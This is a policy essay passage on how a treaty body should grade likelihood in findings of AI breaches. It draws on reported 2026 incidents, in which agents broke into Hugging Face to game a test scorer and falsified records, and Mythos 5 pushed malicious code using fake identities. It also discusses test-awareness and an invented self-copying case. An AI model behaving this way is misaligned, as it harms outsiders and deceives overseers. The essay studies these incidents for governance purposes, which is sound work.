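### Who controls the text

The *International AI Safety Report* had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, but the panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had "full discretion" over the content. In an IPCC approval session, governments can hold up the text until the writers weaken a term, but no government could do so here. In return, no government has to accept the findings, and the report states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of those that supported it.

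The industry reviewers who saw drafts included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses, and the writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". That seems reasonable for a survey of a whole field. In a breach case, however, a developer could influence the choice of likelihood term by commenting privately on a draft accusation, so the treaty body should publish the comments.

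The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including people from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also gives the panel full discretion over the content, but describes the result as a "broad consensus" in which "no member is expected to endorse every single point".

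The phrase "broad consensus" doesn't tell a reader how many members support each finding. Suppose a 40-member panel made 40 findings and each member rejected a different one. Every finding would have 39 supporters, although nobody endorsed the whole report. The phrase could also describe a panel that agreed on 39 findings and split evenly over the last, which in a breach report would probably be the finding that the prohibition was breached. The IPCC avoids this problem by rating agreement separately for each finding. A panel on AI breaches could print the number of members who support each element of the alleged breach.

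The UN report's description of its mandate contains no likelihood scale either, and some of its sentences combine different kinds of claims. One begins, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", then adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. Only the second claim requires that violations have occurred. Elsewhere the report states that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings. The percentage measures the size of the effect, and only "may" expresses how sure the panel is. The panel plans to publish shorter thematic briefs, which would be a good place to test a fixed scale before anyone asks it to assess an accusation.

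### Two incidents in July 2026

Investigations of two July 2026 incidents produced much more specific findings. In the first incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

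The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was also testing agents' cyber abilities. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

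| | Hugging Face break-in | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as fact | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Inferred | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Mythos 5 "likely" reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion |
| Left open | How the behaviour arose in training | When Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real |

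The facts about Hugging Face come from records that some of the agents had tried to falsify. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. They also checked how complete the evidence was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the relevant message traffic. A sample of 100 can support this claim, because if the true share were only 95%, the chance of tracing all 100 messages would be about 0.6% (0.95^100).

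Readers could easily mistake some of these percentages for probabilities. The investigators estimated that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. They had no real doubt that both models took part, so a headline giving a "95% chance" that the research model was involved would understate the finding. A breach report should label every percentage as a share, a rate or a degree of belief.

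Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) in the UK test, which had internet access switched on and some safety filters switched off. Rates from the test should be labelled with those conditions, because UK AISI warned in August that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other conditions.

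It can also be unclear whether an action was "unsanctioned". The Hugging Face agents had been told to use only one specified route to solve each task, and they recognised that the attack was not allowed. The UK institute had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet in this way, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. Without them, a developer accused under a treaty could argue that its system had broken no stated limit, even though most people would say that nobody authorised an attack on a stranger's software. Better evidence about the events wouldn't settle that argument.

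### How the wording on harm changed

UK AISI worded its findings about harm more firmly in October than in August. In August it wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". The accompanying technical paper, as the software developer Simon Willison quotes it, used the phrase "to the best of our knowledge". In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that "no real-world harm was caused".

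The October wording makes a claim about the world, whereas the August wording described the limits of a search. The stronger wording was justified if the institute had ruled out the remaining possibilities in the meantime. If not, the institute had dropped a hedge without new evidence, as the British government did when it moved from "highly likely" to "no alternative conclusion" after the Salisbury poisoning. A treaty body can prevent such confusion by giving a reason in the text whenever it changes a term.

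Anthropic wrote in its October assessment that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". This is consistent with the institute's August finding of some limited real-world effects, since a person who receives a deceptive message has been affected even if nothing worse follows. But one newspaper could accurately report that the incident harmed nobody and another that it affected real people, and their readers would form very different impressions. A treaty that bases penalties on harm therefore has to define harm.

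As with nuclear inspections, the weight of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to detect a breach if there was one. In a separate assessment of four other incidents, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but the test is small. A process that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4), and one that caught three quarters would do so 32% of the time. Planting a few dozen artificial incidents among the transcripts and reporting how many the process caught would be more informative.

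### Findings about motive

In an early report based on OpenAI's own account, the news site The Decoder wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents believed that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, so they were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. They feared a scorer that would read their records and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer.

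The account of the agents' motive changed, but the number of agents that took part didn't have to, so a breach report should put motive in a separate paragraph with its own likelihood and confidence. Under the invented treaty, investigators would not need to establish a motive, because unauthorised self-copying is a breach whatever the system was trying to achieve. Motive would matter more under a rule against deliberate deception.

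To test its explanation, the UK institute took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

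With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still kept attacking in every observed run. When an explicit instruction not to attack was also added, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid reasons than any other model compared, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

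From this, Järviniemi and colleagues infer "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. They state this claim with varying strength. In the summary, they write that the evidence "supports the hypothesis". Later they call the experiments "evidence" for it, and in the conclusion they write that Mythos 5 "likely engages in" such reasoning.

Calling an explanation "likely" indicates how probable it is, but saying that evidence supports it does not, since a supported hypothesis can still be improbable. If a hypothesis starts at 5% and the evidence is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, its probability rises to only about 17%. On both the US and IPCC scales, "likely" means a probability above 50%. A treaty body's editors should check that the summary and the conclusion make the same claim, since a government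 will quote whichever version suits it.

The experiments are also only indirect evidence about July, because they show what Mythos 5 tends to do in reconstructions, much as the developer's past transfers in the log case showed how often its system had acted alone. The researchers acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which nobody has a clear way to verify. They had little information about the model's training, so their evidence about the deeper cause is "relatively indirect".

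### Questions the investigators left open

In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and zero for Opus 5.5. The newer models may have behaved better because Anthropic trained them better, or because they suspected far more often that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. The institute's researchers "cannot confidently attribute" the decrease to better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

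Good test results would be weak evidence that a developer accused of a breach had fixed the problem if the new system would have behaved well even without a fix, for example because it recognised the test. Inspectors could publish how often the system recognised the test alongside how often it misbehaved.

The Hugging Face investigation left other questions open because the terms of access excluded them. The seven questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed on with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Because the investigators did not examine these questions, the lack of an answer is not a result, as it would be if they had looked and could not tell. They also couldn't run experiments on the research model that made up most of the attackers, because OpenAI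 had withdrawn it.

OpenAI also had some influence over the report. It asked for the seventh question, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer was largely yes, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating. The question was fair and the answer is useful, but it also spreads the blame. OpenAI could redact non-public information too, and the investigators edited the report's emphasis and tone after its feedback. They state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions concerns how the research model was trained and used.

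OpenAI still gave the team much more access than most investigators get. It handed over more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and invited the team back twice when the first data proved incomplete. But an investigation that depends on the accused company's invitation can't by itself support a verdict under a treaty. The treaty would have to give inspectors a right of access and let them choose the questions.

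### "Cannot rule out"

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having determined that the model needed them.

Statements of this kind concern what a model might enable someone to do. They don't mean that anyone has done it, or even that the model probably could. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous in this way. Its test flags 95% of dangerous models, but because the company is cautious, it also flags 40% of harmless ones. If the test flags the new model, the probability that it is dangerous is:

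(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.21.

The model is probably harmless, but adding safeguards could still be sensible. If releasing a dangerous model without them would do nine times as much harm as adding them needlessly, the company should add them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. A 21% probability would be far too low to support an accusation under any of the usual standards of proof.

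How strongly "we cannot rule it out" suggests a breach could depend entirely on how the red line is worded. The phrase is hardly evidence of a breach if the rule forbids helping someone make a weapon. But if developers must demonstrate in advance that their systems lack that ability, as the IDAIS signatories want, the phrase comes close to admitting a breach, because the developer has said it can't provide the demonstration. Companies would then have a strong reason to stop using the phrase, or to stop running tests whose results might force them to use it. A treaty with such a rule should therefore specify which tests developers must run.

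Investigators also say what they cannot rule out about their own evidence. Wijk and colleagues thought it "unlikely" that agents had materially altered the message records, but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, had misled them when they used it to analyse the huge volume of data. They noticed no specific lies, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

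The first statement contains a likelihood term, so readers know roughly how much to worry. The second gives no probability but identifies a weakness that someone could fix, for instance by repeating part of the analysis with a different company's model. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, "we cannot rule out" meant that something was unlikely but serious, whereas a company that uses the phrase about a biological risk may not mean "unlikely". A treaty body should define the phrase or replace it with a number.

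### Company attributions of misuse

AI companies also publish findings about people who misuse their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

Unlike "cannot rule out", the company's "high confidence" finding is about a past event, but the confidence level applies only to who was responsible. The company could see in its own records that certain accounts had used the model for hacking. It had to infer who controlled the accounts and who sponsored them. Suppose a company is 95% sure which group was behind an attack and, if it is right about that, 80% sure that a state sponsored the group. The probability that the full attribution is correct is then 0.76 (0.95 × 0.80), which many readers would find surprisingly low for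 "high confidence".

State sponsorship doesn't necessarily make a state legally responsible either, because money or shelter alone might not amount to instructions or control under the 2001 articles. A company has no reason to investigate that question before closing the accounts.

Companies are useful witnesses because they hold records that nobody else can see. But they choose which evidence to publish, and they have reason to name a sophisticated foreign state because doing so makes their failure to stop the misuse look less embarrassing. Anthropic's attribution may still be correct, but a treaty body that repeated "high confidence" from a company's report would be adopting a rating without knowing how it was defined or being able to check its basis. The treaty body should ask for the underlying records and for separate probabilities for the group, the sponsorship and the state's control,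 then make its own assessment.

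## Should graded terms replace the verdict?

A treaty body could replace yes-or-no verdicts on AI breaches with graded statements of how likely it is that a breach occurred, or it could publish those statements first and leave the verdict to someone else. The arguments for replacement are mostly reasons to publish a graded statement, and the case for verdicts is mostly that somebody has to decide.

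### The case for replacement

The case for publishing only graded terms has four premises:

1. Evidence of a breach comes in degrees.
2. A binary verdict discards that information.
3. Readers can use the information.
4. Governments can scale their responses to it.

Evidence comes in degrees. But when the meaning of the rule is also in doubt, someone still has to decide which reading is legally correct, even if the finding gives a separate likelihood for each one.

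A bare verdict loses information. In the forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, rounding forecasts to two categories raised error by 15% on average, even for untrained people working alone. But this loss comes from publishing a verdict by itself, and courts usually publish their reasons too. Those reasons seldom include a probability, which is a good argument for adding one but not for dropping the verdict. Graded wording can also lose information. A 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election defined fourteen likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments, which gave only confidence levels.

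The experiments described earlier suggest that readers can use probabilities if the numbers are in the sentence. But during the hunt for Osama bin Laden, advisers gave President Barack Obama estimates from 30 or 40% up to 95% that bin Laden was in a particular compound in Pakistan, and Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, reply that a range of probabilities can always be combined into a single, clearer figure. Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, reviews Friedman's later book *War and Chance* and reports Friedman's view that the estimates amounted to about two chances in three, although Obama treated the question as fifty-fifty. Heard accepts this but adds that policymaking is competitive and political, so a careful probability helps a decision without determining it. A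 treaty body can fix the confusion by publishing one combined figure, though it can't stop governments from using that figure selectively.

Economic theory gives some support to the claim that responses can be scaled to the strength of the evidence. Siegel and Strulovici (2019), in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, start from the best possible two-verdict system, in which the sentence doesn't depend on how strong the evidence was. They then split the convictions, giving defendants convicted on weaker evidence a shorter sentence and the rest the original one. They prove that some such split always improves on the two-verdict system, judged by its effects on deterrence, mistaken outcomes and the cost of gathering evidence.

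Suppose a tribunal rules against 100 developers, 50 of them with a 0.80 probability of having breached the prohibition and 50 with a 0.98 probability. About ten developers in the first group are innocent, compared with one in the second. The best single fine for all 100 is too high for the first group, so lowering that group's fine somewhat does more good than harm.

Siegel and Strulovici's system convicts nobody who would otherwise go free and lengthens nobody's sentence, which answers the objection that a state shouldn't punish people whose guilt is less than certain. Another worry is that prosecutors would stop looking for evidence once they had enough for the lesser penalty, but in the model an extra verdict can make further evidence more valuable. These results are mathematical and concern criminal defendants, who can't withdraw from a court's jurisdiction the way a state can withdraw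 from a treaty. The lesser penalty also still follows a conviction, so the model refines the verdict rather than replacing it.

### The case for keeping verdicts

Supporters of verdicts also rely on four premises:

1. Deterrence needs a clear line.
2. An accused party will exploit any stated doubt.
3. Hedging lets investigators avoid blame.
4. Sanctions need a trigger.

**Deterrence.** Good experimental evidence shows that people respond to clear lines. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a game by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten bought poker chips for a common pot, and everyone lost money if the pot fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 80% of groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided the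 loss. With a range of 145 to 155, 40% did. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that players still cooperated when they were unsure of the impact of crossing a threshold, but not when they were unsure where the threshold was.

Law shows a similar pattern. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students from Israel and the United States different versions of a scenario, all with the same expected penalty. The students were less inclined to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but enforcement was patchy.

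All of these experiments varied how clear the line was, or compared that with patchy enforcement. A graded finding expresses doubt about whether a developer crossed the line, without changing the line itself. The results therefore support drafting the prohibition precisely, but provide little evidence on whether findings should be graded.

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) found in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty about a penalty can deter. They argue that people are more cautious when a penalty's size or probability is uncertain, provided the expected penalty stays the same. A developer that doesn't know whether its chance of a fine is 20% or 40% might take more care than one that knows it is 30%. But if governments never acted on graded findings, the expected penalty would fall, and deterrence presumably would too. There seems to be no direct test of this on companies or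 states.

Deterrence may matter less for the most serious prohibitions than either side assumes. The OECD-hosted essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control", so developers should have to prove safety in advance.

Accused governments have quoted investigators' hedges to dismiss their findings. In January 2016 a British public inquiry found that two Russians, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitry Kovtun, had killed Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer poisoned with polonium in London in 2006. It also found a "strong probability" that Lugovoy had acted under the direction of the FSB, Russia's security service, and concluded that President Vladimir Putin had "probably" approved the operation. The Kremlin's spokesman refused to treat the findings as a verdict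 because the report used the words "possibly" and "probably", according to TASS's *Kremlin does not perceive Litvinenko death investigation results as verdict*. The Russian channel NTV ran a segment called "Probably and Possibly" (The Independent's *Litvinenko inquiry*).

A European court later found "beyond reasonable doubt" that Lugovoy and Kovtun had carried out the same killing. The firmer wording deprived critics of a slogan, but the Kremlin called this ruling groundless too, according to DW's *Court finds Russia responsible for Litvinenko killing*.

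An accused state can exploit ungraded wording too. In a memorandum to the UN about the OPCW's findings on Ltamenah, the Russian Federation (2020) argued that the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" showed that the investigators had been "unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion". But this argument took up one sentence in several pages of complaints about remote investigation, anonymous witnesses, corroded metal fragments and the size of a crater, so firmer wording would have weakened Russia's case very little.

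These examples show only how one accused government responded. Stated doubt may weaken a finding more among undecided governments, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Vague wording makes it easier for investigators to avoid blame. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, ran an experiment in an accounting setting, where people often want to reach a convenient conclusion. Participants who assessed a probability in words could later redefine the phrase if things went badly. Their assessments were more biased than numerical ones, yet seemed easier to justify. This is a reason to require numbers, because investigators can't later redefine a figure such as 65%.

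Hedging may also protect people from blame less than they expect. According to Heard, Friedman concluded that critics of past intelligence failures blamed analysts for not engaging seriously with uncertainty as often as for being too specific. ODNI tells US analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A treaty body could adopt the same rule, but would need to score its investigators to enforce it. Tribunals can also avoid blame by ruling the evidence insufficient whenever a case is awkward.

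**Triggering sanctions.** Some legal consequences require a decision that a breach occurred. This is the most convincing of the four premises, and it is a legal argument, so experiments can't settle it. But the investigators don't have to make that decision. After the Litvinenko inquiry, Britain was moving towards measures such as freezing Lugovoy's assets, according to DW. The government made that decision, not the judge who led the inquiry. The inquiry had also named Lugovoy, without hedging, as a killer, so the freeze is weak evidence that governments will act on a bare "probably".

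### Four designs for the self-copying case

In the invented self-copying case, investigators put the probability of a breach at 0.65. Suppose the treaty requires clear and convincing evidence and defines that standard as a probability of at least 0.75.

| Design | What the public sees | What happens next | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Breach not established" | The case closes | Tribunal members, who can privately demand more or less proof |
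| Grades only | "65% (likely)", with the elements | Each government decides for itself | Governments, which can treat 65% as proof or as doubt |
| Two-stage finding | The 65%, then a ruling that the accuser has not established a breach | No penalty, but the tribunal can order more investigation | Investigators near 0.75, and whoever appoints the tribunal |
| Rising responses | The 65% and the response that the treaty lists for it | The developer faces inspection and monitoring | Investigators near any step, and the drafters who set the steps |

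Under the verdict-only design, a developer who is 65% likely to be guilty gets the same result as one who is 5% likely to be. Other companies with similar systems learn nothing about the risk, and the accusing government can't tell whether one more witness would have changed the outcome.

Publishing only the grades preserves the information but makes nobody responsible for deciding whether a breach occurred. An ally of the accused would say a 65% likelihood of breach leaves reasonable doubt and do nothing, while the accuser might suspend a trade agreement at its own legal risk. A developer from a small country could face penalties that one from a powerful country would escape, even if the likelihood of breach were the same.

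A two-stage finding keeps both the information in a graded term and the decision in a verdict. The OPCW already splits its Syrian investigations between two teams in a related way. *Judicial Mechanism Design* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2023) identifies forces that may explain why courts separate fact-finding from sentencing.

Dividing the work can also make people careless. In a theoretical model, Huey (2024) finds that someone who only decides whether to convict may convict more readily when another person sets the sentence and bears the burden of departing from the lawful sentence. A tribunal might similarly find a breach in a doubtful case because it expected governments to soften the sanctions. It should therefore have to state its own probability and give reasons for it. If it only checked whether the investigators' number was above 0.75, the investigators would have decided the case.

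A treaty can avoid an all-or-nothing outcome by tying stricter responses to higher probabilities of a breach. It might require the developer to preserve its logs once the probability reached 0.20, admit inspectors at 0.40 and accept outside monitoring at 0.60. Unlike these steps, fines, expulsion from the treaty and orders to delete a model would seriously harm an innocent developer and may be hard to reverse.

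The best arrangement is probably a two-stage finding in which responses get stronger as the likelihood of a breach rises, even before a verdict. At a likelihood of 0.65, the developer would have to preserve its logs, admit inspectors and accept monitoring, but it would face no penalty unless a tribunal found a breach. However, a hostile government could burden a competitor with inspections by making accusations that reach a likelihood of only 0.40. The treaty could limit repeated accusations based on the same evidence.

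### Pressure to move an estimate across the threshold

Suppose further interviews lead the investigators to raise the probability that nobody authorised the copying from 0.80 to 0.92. The probability of a breach becomes:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.74.

The developer escapes a penalty by one percentage point. If the investigators had chosen 0.94 instead of 0.92 for the same element, the total would have been 0.76 and the developer would have been penalized. Interview evidence is not precise enough to distinguish 0.92 from 0.94, so a government could press for the higher figure without asking anyone to say something plainly false. The wording would not change either, because both totals are "likely" on the US directive's scale.

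An investigator would need very little new evidence to justify raising the probability of a breach from 0.74 to 0.76. A clue that was only about 11% more probable if there had been a breach than if there hadn't would be enough, and an investigator who wanted the higher figure could easily find one.

Choosing a figure to secure a particular verdict is harder when different teams estimate each element. One team could estimate the copying, another the attribution and a third the authorisation, each assuming that the preceding elements were true, and none would see the others' figures until all had submitted their own. The authorisation team would not know whether choosing 0.92 or 0.94 would change the verdict. This works less well if the same server log supports two elements, because one team should then assess both. It also works less well in a small organisation, where people will talk to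 each other about their estimates.

Recording individual estimates also makes later changes visible. Suppose five investigators write down their probabilities of a breach before discussing the case: 0.66, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.81. Both the average and the median, or middle value, are 0.74. If the most suspicious investigator raised 0.81 to 0.95, the average would rise to about 0.77, above the 0.75 threshold, but the median would stay at 0.74. The treaty should therefore specify the median in advance. To move it above 0.75, at least one investigator who had been below the threshold would have to change position, and that investigator's original estimate would still be on file.

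People should be free to change their minds after a discussion, so a change isn't evidence of misconduct, but the record lets others ask why. ODNI requires US analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning led to a changed judgment, and it has an independent ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about political pressure. A treaty body needs both the requirement and the ombuds.

Some drafters might prefer a buffer, with any estimate between 0.70 and 0.80 leading to more investigation instead of a ruling. This would replace one sensitive boundary with two. Each would attract less pressure, because crossing it would change the outcome less, but an accused government could still push for an estimate of 0.79 to delay a ruling.

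### Scoring the body's record

If a body publishes probabilities, others can measure its errors with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The table compares the probabilities for four invented claims with the yes-or-no rulings that a threshold of 0.75 would have produced.

| Stated probability | Truth | Squared error of the probability | Squared error of the ruling |
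|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Breach | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.65 | Breach | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.65 | No breach | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.20 | No breach | 0.04 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.15** | **0.25** |

An investigator who answered 50% every time to avoid blame would also score 0.25, which is poor. The comparison is a little unfair to the tribunal, because "not established" doesn't mean that the probability is zero, though many readers will take it that way.

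The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell true accusations from false ones. If half of all accusations were true, a body that always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell which accusations were true. Reviewers should therefore also group the claims by stated probability and check what share of each group was true.

A handful of cases would show almost nothing about whether a body's ratings are well calibrated. Suppose it gives each of ten accusations a 0.65 probability of being true, and the truth about all ten eventually comes out. If the body is perfectly calibrated, between four and nine will be true about 96% of the time. If it is badly overconfident and only half of such accusations are true, the count will still fall in that range about 83% of the time. With 200 accusations, which a treaty body might take decades to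 reach, the expected numbers of true accusations would be 130 and 100, and chance would rarely hide the difference.

Unresolved cases make the record misleading as well as short. A guilty developer may eventually confess or leak documents, but an innocent one can seldom prove that nothing happened. Suppose the body correctly rates 100 accusations as 65% likely to be true, and the truth emerges in 60% of the 65 real breaches and 20% of the other 35 cases. Reviewers would see 39 true accusations and 7 false ones. Because about 85% of the resolved accusations were true, they would wrongly conclude that the body's estimates were far too cautious.

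Treating the tribunal's rulings as the truth would not solve this, because the tribunal relies partly on the investigators' figures. The body would do better to score smaller predictions that can be checked soon, such as whether a second laboratory will match the files to the same model. It could also test its investigators on a few hundred staged cases with known answers. These would reveal ordinary overconfidence, but not how the investigators behave when a powerful government is angry with them.

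### A model finding

The draft below uses the US directive's terms. That scale doesn't make clear which term applies when a probability falls on the boundary between two terms, so the draft assumes the body's rule is to use the one closer to an even chance. The draft also states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.

> There is a 65% chance (likely) that the developer breached the treaty and a 35% chance that it did not. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we have not interviewed everyone who could have approved the transfer. The probabilities already account for our doubts about the evidence. A breach requires all three elements in the table, and the probability of each assumes that the elements above it are true.

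| Element | Likelihood | Confidence and reason | What would change the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copied itself to the outside computer | 95% (very likely) | High. The server's logs match the hosting company's own copies. | Login records showing that a person moved the files |
| It was this developer's system | 85% (very likely) | Medium. The files resemble the developer's model, but other companies use some of the same components. | A comparison with the developer's own copy of the model |
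| Nobody authorised the copying | 80% (likely) | Low. We found no record of approval, but three managers have not yet spoken to us. | The three interviews |

> If none of the three managers approved the transfer, we expect to raise the probability of a breach to 77%. If one of them credibly reports having approved it, the probability will fall to about 4%. These figures treat approval by any member of staff as authorisation. If the treaty requires written approval for each transfer, the probability of a breach is already 77%. We have not assessed which reading is correct, or whether the developer's government is responsible. Before discussing the case, five investigators separately recorded estimates of 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 78%.

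Confidence is low here mainly because the estimate could soon change a lot. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that confidence ratings are most useful when they indicate how far new information might shift a probability. Giving the estimate that would follow each possible interview result, 77% or 4%, shows readers this. These figures are consistent with today's estimate of 65% only if the investigators think there is about a five in six chance that the managers will report no approval (5/6 × 0.77 + 1/6 × 0.04 = 0.65).

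A tribunal with a threshold of 75% would first have to decide what "authorisation" means. If only written approval counts, the probability of a breach would be just over the threshold, and the tribunal should check the investigators' reasoning with particular care. If any approval counts, the probability would be 65%, and the tribunal should order the three interviews. If it had to rule before they took place, it should say that the accuser had not established a breach rather than that the developer did not breach the treaty, because a breach would still be more likely than not.
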